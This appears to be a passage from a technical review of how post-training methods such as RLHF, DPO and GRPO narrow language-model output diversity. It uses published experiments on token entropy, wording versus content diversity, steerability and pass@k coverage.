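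They apply the result to word choice and to problem solving. A person may barely care which of two synonyms a sentence uses, but the optimal policy would still pick one of them nearly every time. This requires at least a slight preference for one synonym, because an exact tie would leave the reference model's odds unchanged, but raters who prefer typical text would have that preference. In their geometry example, 60 percent of the preferred solutions use classical methods and 40 percent use coordinates. If a hard problem needs coordinates, a model at the optimum may repeatedly try the classical approach and fail. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but only the geometry case is a loss of strategy.

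Researchers disagree about what to blame. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to the maximization of expected reward and treats the penalty as a force in the opposite direction. The disagreement mostly disappears when the penalty is written out:

−β · KL(π, π_ref) = β · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

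The first term on the right is a bonus for the policy's own entropy. The second discourages text to which the reference model assigns low probability. Removing the full penalty would also remove the entropy bonus and make the collapse worse. The remaining objection is that a single coefficient, β, scales both terms, so a developer who wants more variety must also accept a stronger pull toward the reference model. Slocum and colleagues therefore give the entropy term its own coefficient. When that coefficient is 1 and the reference model gives each option equal probability, a preference held by a 60 percent majority is reflected in 60 percent of the answers.

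Proportional answers aren't always better. Raters disagreed 37 percent of the time in the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of this may have been noise. If so, siding with the majority corrects errors. Their method worked best somewhere between the standard objective and full proportionality. The figure of 98 percent applies to a perfect solution to the objective, and a real training run may stop well short of that.

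### What moves entropy in practice

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems and varied the training settings. Accuracy in the table is averaged over 64 samples per problem, then over five problem sets. Before GRPO training, the model scored 20.4 percent.

| Training | Token entropy | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 |
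| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 |
| Upper clipping limit raised | 0.539 | 44.0 |
| Lower clipping limit loosened | 0.016 | 43.9 |
| Only tokens with advantages of zero or more | 0.015 | 42.3 |
| Only tokens with advantages of zero or less | 0.884 | 42.7 |
| Entropy held near its starting level | 0.309 | 45.4 |

Clipping affects entropy because its limits are proportional to a token's probability before the update. With the usual limit of 20 percent, a token with probability 0.01 stops gaining from an update once it reaches 0.012. A token with probability 0.9 would have to pass 1.08, which is impossible, so the upper limit mainly holds back rare tokens. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit to 28 percent, rare tokens that had led to correct answers could gain more, and entropy rose during training. Loosening the lower limit to 28 percent let rare tokens in wrong answers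 fall further, which worsened the collapse.

Rounding can also lower entropy. Petrenko and colleagues found that bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training software, makes the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one too high on average. Tokens that are becoming more likely then reach the ratio's upper limit too soon, and tokens that are becoming less likely reach its lower limit too late, so entropy drops for a reason unrelated to the problems or the reward.

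GRPO often divides a batch of samples into parts and updates the model after each part. By the last update, the samples come from a slightly outdated version of the model, so researchers call them off-policy data. With more updates per batch, entropy fell faster under default clipping and rose faster with the raised upper limit. The extra updates improved the reward on the training problems but increased test accuracy by less than one percentage point.

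Narrower training data also lowered entropy. Jin and colleagues compared random subsets of the problems with less diverse subsets of the same size, which they built by clustering. The less diverse subsets produced lower entropy at every size but one, and entropy also fell as the subsets shrank. Accuracy fell surprisingly little, and a model trained on 616 problems performed about as well as one trained on the full set.

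Tokens with positive advantages were the main cause of the collapse. A positive advantage raises the probability of the sampled token, which was usually likely already, and lowers the probability of every alternative. A negative advantage moves probability from the sampled token to the alternatives. Entropy was the lowest in the table when training used only tokens with positive advantages, and the highest when it used only tokens with negative advantages.

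The model became more overconfident as its entropy collapsed. Before training, it generally gave its correct answers higher probability than its wrong ones. GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them, so the model's confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. A training term that lowered entropy made this worse, and an entropy bonus made it milder. Training with the checker made the model more accurate, but it makes sense that its confidence became less useful, since GRPO's reward includes nothing for recognizing doubtful answers.

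### Accuracy gains without the collapse

For the last row of the table, Jin and colleagues measured the model's entropy on 1,000 training prompts before training and used the result, 0.366, as a target. During training they added an entropy bonus whenever entropy was below the target, and they kept strengthening the bonus until entropy recovered. Entropy dropped sharply at first, then climbed back and fluctuated around the target. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 10.0 to 34.0 percent, compared with 31.4 percent for ordinary GRPO with four updates per batch. The model did worse than ordinary GRPO on programming problems, which were not part of the training, scoring 6.3 percent against 12.4.

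So the gain in mathematics does not require entropy collapse. The runs with only positive advantages and those with only negative advantages also support this, since their entropies differ by a factor of 60 but their accuracies differ by less than half a point. Yu and colleagues likewise found that entropy curves gave no stable ranking of their six algorithms by accuracy. The exponential curve of Cui and colleagues describes training without intervention, and they say it may not be universal.

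High entropy does not guarantee improvement either. When Cui and colleagues added a plain entropy bonus to GRPO, small coefficients did almost nothing and a large one made entropy explode. An intermediate value kept entropy stable but gave no better accuracy than their other runs. A KL penalty also stabilized entropy, but accuracy got worse. Petrenko and colleagues found that entropy over the whole of training predicted test accuracy better than entropy at the end, and that a difference confined to the last few steps hardly mattered. This would make sense if variety helps mainly by letting the model find good answers during training.

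None of these runs shows that the model kept its strategies, because an entropy bonus rewards varied wording as much as varied strategy. In the run that held entropy near 0.37, the model may have kept its original strategies, or it may have lost some and made up the entropy with more varied wording.

### Wording, method and an indifferent reward

Like the RLVR checker, the formulas apply equally to differences in wording and differences in method. Training can still affect methods differently, because some succeed more often than others. Suppose a model chooses equally between two methods, one of which leads to a correct answer 90 percent of the time and the other 60 percent. If training can teach the model to carry out both methods without mistakes, the optimum under a weak KL penalty keeps the correct answers in their original proportions, so the methods shift only mildly, to shares of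 60 and 40 percent. But if the model can't get better at carrying out either method, training can raise the reward only by changing how often the model chooses each one. The expected rewards are then 0.9 and 0.6, and at β = 0.1 the model uses the better method for about 95 percent of its answers. At β = 0.01 the other method practically disappears, even on problems where it is the only one that works, unless the model can recognize those problems in advance.

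If the choice between "so" and "thus" has no effect on correctness, the optimal policy in both cases keeps the original odds between them. The pressure on wording comes from format rewards, raters' preferences and the drift that the ordinary policy gradient adds during training.

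## How much of the lost variety is phrasing and how much is content

The most familiar complaint about post-trained models is about their style. According to the overview *Generative AI mode collapse*, their outputs "start to sound the same", and readers have coined names such as "ChatGPTese" for the result. If entropy collapse affects only style, a post-trained model's answers to one prompt should share a voice but differ in content about as much as the base model's answers do. Researchers can test this by sampling many answers to each prompt and measuring variety in wording and content separately.

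### Summaries of the same post

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, ran an early test of this kind. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts. One version had only supervised fine-tuning, and another then had RLHF as well, using a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Each version wrote 16 summaries for each of 500 posts.

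Their measure of wording, EAD, counts the distinct sequences of one to five tokens in a set of texts and corrects for length. Their measure of content uses Sentence-BERT, a network that turns each text into a list of numbers (an embedding), with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The measure is the average distance between these lists. Their third measure uses a classifier that predicts whether sentences from two texts imply or contradict each other, and the score rises with more contradictions and fewer implications. In their conference slides, Kirk and Mediratta label the three as form, topic or content, and logic.

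Each measure has two versions. Per-input diversity compares the 16 summaries of each post with one another and averages the result over posts. Across-input diversity compares summaries of different posts, using one summary per post. Since the posts are about different things, a fall in across-input diversity suggests that the model writes in a similar way whatever the subject.

Compared with SFT, RLHF greatly reduced the diversity of both wording and content among summaries of the same post. Diversity across posts fell only slightly, and the logical measure showed no meaningful difference. The slight fall across posts seems to reflect a shared style. The large fall within posts is harder to attribute to style because it affected content as well as wording.

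When Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries from the SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward, across-input diversity of wording and content was at least as high as under SFT. So the house style seems to come from training the model on the reward, not just from which summaries the reward model scores highest. A stronger KL penalty toward the more varied SFT model didn't restore the variety, and per-input diversity fell further.

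This experiment can't show how much variety SFT had already removed, because it didn't include a base model for comparison. The result also didn't carry over to general instructions, where a first round of tests found no meaningful difference between SFT and RLHF models. Kirk and colleagues suspect that this is due to their measures, which suit texts of about a sentence, while RLHF models tend to write longer answers.

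### Similar content in varied words

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, added the base model to the comparison. They used Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers publish a checkpoint (a copy of the model) after every stage of training. They tested 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and questions about contested values. They sampled 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6.

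Two of the finished models matter most here. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct answers directly. Both went through SFT, then direct preference optimization (DPO), then RLVR. The table gives the diversity of their wording (EAD) and content (Sentence-BERT) on seven of the tasks, with higher numbers meaning more variety:

| Task | Wording: base | Think | Instruct | Content: base | Think | Instruct |
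|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Contested values (PRISM) | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Reddit summaries (TL;DR) | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Geometry (MATH) | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
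| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Content became less varied on all 15 tasks in both models. On average, its diversity fell from 0.32 to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The effective number of different answers among the 16, which Karouzos and colleagues calculate from the embeddings, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. Wording became more varied on 10 of the 15 tasks, so by these measures most tasks lost variety in content but not in phrasing. Wording became less varied on the other five, which were the same for both models: XSum, GSM8K, MATH algebra and the programming sets HumanEval and MBPP.

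Part of the jump in wording diversity on stories, from 0.23 to 0.80, could come from less repetition within each answer. EAD counts distinct sequences in all 16 answers together, so repetition inside a single answer lowers the score. If a base model writes 16 stories and each repeats a different sentence for a page, the set scores low on wording and high on content. A trained model that stopped repeating itself would then score higher on wording without having learned any new styles. EAD also can't detect a shared tone, because two stories can have the same cadence and the same kind of ending without a phrase in common. The embeddings may err the other way, by scoring answers with the same layout as closer in meaning than they are. Still, an error of this kind would have to be very large to explain a fall of nearly two thirds in content diversity while wording diversity held up.

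In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in stories, using a different measure of content. They gave 100 writing prompts to models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families and used GPT-4.1 mini to judge how far pairs of stories overlapped in concept and theme. Compared with SFT models, models that had also gone through reinforcement learning wrote stories that were 3.6 standard deviations more varied in wording but 4.7 standard deviations less varied in concept and theme.

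On 108 programming tasks, by contrast, the reinforcement-trained models varied less than SFT models in both wording and code structure. The difference was 1.2 standard deviations for wording and 2.4 for structure, which was measured after making variable names uniform. Wording also narrowed on HumanEval and MBPP in the Olmo results. A plausible reason is that wording can vary less freely in a program than in a story, so the two kinds of variety tend to rise and fall together.

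A more direct way to rule out style is to ask questions whose answers leave no room for it. *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) adapts two psychology experiments. In one, people pick which of 88 color chips goes best with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation". In the other, they say which of two things is more similar to a third, for example whether a whale or a penguin is more like a finch. Murthy and colleagues put these questions to ten open models, and imitated a population of different people by changing the temperature or the text before the question.

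In the color task, models trained on human or AI preferences varied no more than their counterparts without that training, except for the Gemma models when the variation came from temperature. Results on the similarity task were much the same. Phrasing can hardly explain a difference in which color a model picks, so this is evidence of a loss of content, but only modest evidence because the difference was small in several model families. No model of either kind came near the human level of variation on colors, so preference training narrowed an already narrow range.

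### Fewer mistakes, and fewer kinds of correct answer

Losing content can be an improvement if only wrong answers disappear. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) starts from the hypothesis that alignment removes only low-quality information.

Karouzos and colleagues tested this on six tasks where a program can check the answer. They measured content diversity among all 16 answers, then among only the correct ones. If training had merely removed mistakes, diversity would not have fallen among the correct answers. On IFEval, where the model has to follow instructions about format, 83 percent of the fall remained among the correct answers. On the three sets of mathematics problems, 57 to 64 percent remained, on MBPP 38 percent, and on HumanEval less than 10 percent.

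These shares are rough, and the published distances for the finished Think model alone give higher shares. On GSM8K, for example, its diversity fell by 0.121 among all answers and by 0.085 among correct answers, so about 70 percent of the drop remains when only correct answers are counted. The comparison also uses only problems with at least two correct answers among the 16. For a weak base model these are mostly the easy problems, so the base model and the trained model are not always compared on the same problems.

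The base model's correct answers already varied little, with an effective number of 1.7 on GSM8K, against 1.3 for Think. Karouzos and colleagues also removed Think's reasoning before scoring its answers, so the figures describe the final write-up of a solution and can't establish how many methods the model has for reaching it.

Voting results are another sign that the lost variety is not only in phrasing. Sampling a model 16 times and taking the most common answer often beats a single attempt, and the vote counts only final answers, regardless of wording or method. On algebra problems, Think with its reasoning switched off and RL-Zero-Math, which had reinforcement learning but no SFT or DPO, both solved about 49 percent on one attempt. Voting raised RL-Zero-Math's score by 15 points and Think's by 7. This is probably because RL-Zero-Math's wrong answers were more varied, and so less likely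 to outvote the right one, while Think repeated the same mistake more often.

Shypula and colleagues count only the variety that is useful to a user. In their programming tasks, the prompt describes the inputs and leaves open what the program should compute. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something, and two programs count as the same if they return the same outputs. Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which 8 run, and all 8 do different things. A trained model also writes 32, of which 28 run, but half of those are duplicates. The trained model's working programs are more repetitive, but the user still gets 14 different working programs from it instead of 8.

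By this standard, preference-tuned models (those trained with DPO or reinforcement learning) were more diverse than base or SFT models, in both programs and stories. Among valid programs alone, however, the preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than the SFT models. Both results hold because training raised the share of valid programs more than it raised the share of duplicates. The first result matters to someone who wants many good ideas from a fixed number of samples. The second is more relevant to narrowing, because it shows that training concentrated the model's good answers as well as removing its bad ones.

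Variety can also move from the set of answers into each answer. Suppose ten people ask a model whether to rent or buy a home. A base model might argue for renting five times and buying five times, while an aligned model sets out both cases every time. The aligned model's ten answers are nearly identical, but each reader sees more of the debate. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* raises this possibility because aligned models write longer answers. Any measure that compares whole answers, including those used on Olmo, would count the change as a loss of variety.

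### Variety that a different prompt brings back

A model that gives little variety under an ordinary prompt may still be able to produce other answers. *Verbalized Sampling* traces much of the lost diversity to typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text. The paper bases this idea on findings from cognitive psychology and reports the bias in preference data.

Even a weak bias of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose the reward includes a small bonus proportional to the logarithm of an answer's probability under the reference model. The KL-regularized optimum then raises the reference model's odds between two equally good answers to a power greater than one. If the bonus has the same weight as the KL penalty, the power is two, so odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1. The most typical joke comes to dominate even though no rater thought the others were worse as jokes.

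The proposed remedy changes the prompt without changing the model's weights. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which the model might list joke A with a probability of 0.35, joke B with 0.25 and so on, and a program then draws one joke from the list. In creative writing, this method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did, and more capable models gained more.

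The stated probabilities may add little variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized-sampling prompt with a plain request to list many answers, on simple questions with many possible answers. With up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 92 percent of the possible answers for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 93 percent for GPT-4o, compared with 89 and 78 percent for the original prompt. The list itself seems to help, since a model writing its fifth joke has the first four in its context and can avoid repeating them.

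Neither version of the prompt changes the weights, so the model could already produce every joke in the list. Training had suppressed those jokes under the direct request without erasing them. But a list written to avoid repetition may not resemble the base model's distribution, so verbalized sampling shows only that the model can still produce variety on request, not that it retains all of the base model's variety.

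The format of the prompt also affects diversity. Chat models normally receive a user's message inside a template, which uses special markers to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five post-trained models the same requests with and without the template. Across nine tasks, answers were more diverse without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. When they asked for 1,024 random news items, the answers covered sports, health, politics and other topics without the template, but mostly science with it. Token entropy was also lower with the template, especially early in the answer.

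Removing only the special markers increased variety a little, and removing all signs of a dialogue increased it most. Yun and colleagues conclude that the template triggers habits learned in fine-tuning. If so, some of the narrowing occurs only in certain contexts. The choice of news topic is a matter of content, so this is also evidence that the narrowing isn't purely stylistic. However, more varied answers are not necessarily good, and on tasks such as GSM8K and IFEval the models did best when the prompt format matched the one used in fine-tuning.

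Karouzos and colleagues tried a similar intervention on Think by making it answer without reasoning first. On most tasks, the variety of content either barely changed or fell further, and they conclude that the collapse lies in the weights. In their figures, however, diversity roughly doubled on the three summarization tasks. The summaries also became much worse, so the extra variety may have been mostly mistakes. On one set of news articles, a judging model preferred Think's summaries to the reference summaries 98 percent of the time with reasoning and 50 percent without it.

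### When asking no longer works

A model that can still express varied views on request may lose that ability with stronger training. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes two effects that training can have on a model's views. Default collapse means the model nearly always takes one side when the prompt leaves the choice open. Loss of steerability means it no longer takes the other side when told to.

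They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two answers that reflect opposite ends of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to choose one end every time, using SFT for all three models, DPO for GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF for Llama. To see whether the effect spread to new topics, they left all questions about work and family out of training.

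Under SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Steerability took longer to fall, and at first the models could still answer from either side when instructed to. With more training, or with a weaker KL penalty under DPO and RLHF, they increasingly gave the trained answer regardless of the instruction. Steerability declined even later when the models had to reply in their own words, and some models that no longer chose the opposing option could still argue for it.

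When a model gives the individualist answer even after being told to take the collectivist side, most such failures seem to reflect confusion about which answer the instruction called for, rather than individualism as an end. Dierking and colleagues tested this by asking the model which of the two answers expressed a given value. A model that was keeping to its own view should still be able to identify the matching answer, but in most cases where the instruction failed, the model could not. On a smaller group of questions, it identified the answer but did not give it.

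The fully trained Llama models scored near zero on both recognition and steerability. Dierking and colleagues then fine-tuned them on recognition questions alone. After a small number of updates, both scores were above 90 percent on new questions, and the models largely kept their trained default. It seems unlikely that so little training taught the opposing values from scratch, so even views that no instruction could bring out had probably survived in some form. However, the recognition questions are worded similarly to the steering instructions, and part of the recovery may be transfer between two similar tasks.

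If a new prompt brings variety back, training had only suppressed it. If no prompt does, the variety may be gone, or it may need a little training to return. Dierking and colleagues deliberately made their training one-sided, whereas ordinary post-training combines many aims. Their experiment therefore shows what strong pressure can do, but it does not estimate how much variety commercial models have lost.

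### How much of the loss belongs to reinforcement learning

Most of these comparisons treat post-training as a single block. Since the Olmo developers publish a checkpoint after each stage, Karouzos and colleagues could divide the loss between the stages. The table gives the change in content diversity at each one, as a percentage of the base model's diversity and averaged over the 15 tasks:

| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
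|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | | | | 93 |

SFT caused most of the loss in variety. Think was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and a model trained to imitate two others will tend to reproduce their narrow range. Instruct's examples came from more sources, and it lost less at this stage. However, Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think model after SFT, so its figure of −38 combines a steep loss with a partial recovery. The data sources are therefore a likely cause of the difference, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect.

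Reinforcement learning changed the average very little, raising it for Think and lowering it for Instruct. More than half of Instruct's average loss came from GSM8K, where the loss was 37 points. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think's variety had already reached its lowest point and could only increase, while Instruct still had variety to lose.

Think's reinforcement stage largely fits the stylistic reading. During this stage, the diversity of its wording fell by about 4 percent, while the diversity of its content rose by about 13 percent. In Instruct's reinforcement stage, wording became less varied on all 15 tasks, by about 6 percent on average, but content also narrowed, by about 9 percent. The stylistic reading therefore fits the reinforcement stage of Think but not of Instruct, and it doesn't fit either model's post-training as a whole.

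The 93 percent for RL-Zero, an average over six models, is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these models had not learned much. On GSM8K they solved between 50 and 61 percent of problems on one attempt, and the base model solved 56. Training that barely changes what a model can do will naturally leave its variety in place. One RL-Zero model, trained for longer on programming, did improve sharply on HumanEval, from 1.6 to 66.5 percent. Its answers were as varied overall as the base model's, and its correct programs had almost the same variety of structure, although their embeddings were closer together. But its score on MBPP rose only from 23.9 to 25.4 percent, which suggests that it had mainly learned the answer format HumanEval expects.

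The small losses in Olmo also don't contradict the large one that Kirk and colleagues measured between SFT and RLHF. They used a learned reward model, which rarely gives two responses the same score, while Olmo's reinforcement stage used verifiable rewards. Training against human preferences should therefore narrow content more than training against a checker. The comparison suggests this, but the two experiments also differ in model, task and starting point.

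The 93 percent is compatible with entropy collapse, because none of the Olmo measures is token entropy, which can fall a long way while finished answers still differ from each other about as much as before. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates token entropy from the diversity of finished answers in a controlled series of models, and finds that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently.

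Karouzos and colleagues studied a single family of 7-billion-parameter models at one temperature, and larger models may differ. Temperature probably matters less, at least for the base model, whose content diversity was only 11 percent lower at 0.6 than at the recommended setting of 1.0. Within those limits, most of the lost variety was content, and most of it was lost before reinforcement learning began. Comparing a finished chat model with its base model can therefore show that post-training reduced variety, but attributing the loss to reinforcement learning requires testing the checkpoints in between.

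## How many problems a model can still solve: pass@k before and after training

Training can make a model's answers less varied without reducing its ability, since the answers that disappear may be wrong or redundant. Pass@k helps check whether ability was lost, because it falls only if some problems have become harder for the model to solve. After RLVR, pass@k often rises for small k and falls for large k.

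### How the curves cross

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, the model solves the easier one on 30 percent of attempts and the harder one on 2 percent. After training, it solves the easier one on 90 percent of attempts and never solves the harder one. If the success rate on a problem is p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Averaging this over both problems gives pass@k:

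| Attempts (k) | 1 | 4 | 7 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| After training | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Training almost tripled the model's accuracy on a single attempt but halved its pass@k at large k, which researchers often call coverage. The pass@k curves for the model before and after training cross at k = 7.

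Because 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ rises whenever p rises, training that helped on every problem would raise the whole pass@k curve. If the curves from before and after training cross, the model must have become worse at some problem. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) therefore treats a crossing as a sign that training has redistributed success among prompts, not as proof that the base model's abilities set a ceiling.

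The example simplifies by setting the success rate on the harder problem to zero. If the rate had instead fallen to one in a thousand, 256 attempts would still have a 23 percent chance of including a success, and pass@256 would be 0.61. 256 samples are usually too few to distinguish a problem that the model can no longer solve from one that it solves once in ten thousand attempts.

### Base models overtake their trained versions

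Yue and colleagues found crossings in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Most of their mathematics models were 7- to 32-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 that other researchers had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. The reward depended only on the final answer. For programming, they tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 12,000 competition problems and a stronger 14-billion-parameter model, DeepCoder. For visual reasoning, they trained a Qwen model on geometry problems with diagrams.

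They sampled between 128 and 1,024 answers per mathematics problem at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which limits the choice at each position to the fewest likeliest tokens that make up 95 percent of the probability. Each base model received the same prompt as its trained version, without worked examples. This put the base models at a disadvantage, and they often produced badly formatted or meaningless text.

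The trained models solved more problems with a single attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate math and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, models known for strong results on that competition led their base models by nearly 30 points with one attempt but fell behind with more attempts.

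To follow the change over time, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, and kept 821 others for testing. The table gives percentages:

| GRPO steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Pass@256 | Test problems: pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
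| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while pass@256 fell by 2 points. On the test problems, the tradeoff was much better early in training. The first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than 1 point, while the next 300 raised pass@1 by 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4.

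The base model also does not always overtake the trained model as k grows. When Yue and colleagues trained the same base model with six algorithms, pass@256 on the test problems ranged from 67.0 to 69.7 percent, and three of the six were slightly above the base model's 69.1. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 also improved coverage a little. Adding a weak KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse, although the penalty might be expected to preserve the base model's range.

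On AIME 2024, the Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a range of about 50 programming problems, one was solved only after training and four only before it.

Yue and colleagues also tested whether the base model might have written the trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, the exponential of a text's average negative log probability per token, which is low when a model assigns the text high probability. For two AIME problems, they took 16 solutions from each model and computed their perplexity under the base model. The perplexities of the trained model's solutions were at the lower end of the range for the base model's own, which suggests that training favored text the base model was already likely to produce.

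This measurement covers only two problems, and averaging over tokens can hide a rare step. In a 1,000-token solution, a single token that the base model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 raises perplexity by only about 1 percent. So the measurement can't establish whether training ever produces new strategies.

Coverage rose with distillation, in which developers fine-tune a model on a stronger model's answers. Yue and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and its pass@k was well above the base model's at every k tested. They conclude that distillation can introduce reasoning patterns that the base model lacked. The Olmo model Think lost most of its variety of content during distillation. The models differ, but the two results suggest that a model's answers can become more alike while it learns to solve more problems.

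### Raising the temperature does not restore coverage

If lower entropy were the whole cause of the lost coverage, restoring the entropy should bring the coverage back. Yue and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-7B and its trained version. For each set of problems, they measured the base model's output entropy at temperature 0.6, then raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy roughly matched. On AMC23, a set of American school competition problems, this took a temperature of 0.9, which raised the trained model's entropy from 0.22 to 0.47.

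The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Yue and colleagues conclude that the fall in entropy contributes to the loss of coverage but does not fully explain it.

This result makes sense because temperature affects every token choice, whether or not the choice matters. Suppose one token decides between two methods, and at a temperature of 0.6 the trained model chooses the usual method 999 times for every time it chooses the rare one. Raising the temperature to 0.9 reduces the odds to about 100 to 1, so the rare method still appears in only 1 percent of answers. Suppose the answer also contains a hundred independent choices of wording, each split 70 to 30. At the higher temperature, each split becomes 64 to 36, which adds about 0.06 bits per choice and 6 bits in total. The model could therefore reach the base model's total entropy with nearly all the added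 entropy in its wording.

The top-p setting may have made recovery even harder. If it stayed at 0.95, as in the main experiments, the program would have discarded the rare method in this example, because the usual method alone has 99 percent of the probability.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found a similar result with a newer model, a reinforcement-trained version of Qwen3-4B. On 120 AIME problems, its pass@256 was 58.3 percent at a temperature of 0.4, 61.4 percent at 0.6 and 59.1 percent at 0.8. Combining the trained model with its base model raised the share solved to 67.5 percent. The combined system sampled from the base model when the two models agreed on the next token and used the trained model's top choice when they disagreed. Drawing on the base model's own probabilities therefore helped more than raising the temperature.

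The mismatch also occurs outside mathematics. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) matched the entropy of an Olmo model's training data only by raising the model's temperature to about 1.9. The resulting text was still unlike the data and scored worse on precision.

A model can also have lower entropy without losing coverage. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) studies looped language models, which run text through the same layers several times before producing a token. A training method that also rewarded the intermediate passes led to lower output entropy than GRPO, but pass@k rose more steeply with extra attempts on every problem set. Comparing two models' entropy is therefore not enough to tell which will gain more from repeated sampling.

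### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In mathematics, part of the base models' advantage at large k could come from lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64 percent chance of solving any given problem within 1,024 attempts.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that lucky answers of this kind explain why base models catch up. One example is an AIME problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The Qwen2.5-32B base model wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square and misplaced the intersection of its diagonals, but still got the correct answer, 480.

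Wen and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so they used an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to judge each one three times. They reported results under three rules, which accepted a solution if at least one, a majority or all three of the judgments approved it.

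Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR-trained version, on five sets of problems. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up or moved ahead. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because the problems came out after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was much less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model soon found valid solutions, and there was none on Minerva. They suggest this is because Minerva's physics problems and free-form answers were too different from the training data.

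Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only answers can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to a correct answer 80 percent of the time and flawed reasoning 20 percent of the time, and 30 percent of the samples use sound reasoning. The average reward is 0.38, with a standard deviation of 0.49. Under GRPO, sound solutions then have an average advantage of about +0.87 and flawed ones about −0.37, so training favors sound reasoning on average. But flawed solutions that reach a correct answer still get positive advantages, and in their own training run, many correct answers to easy problems still rested on flawed reasoning after 180 steps.

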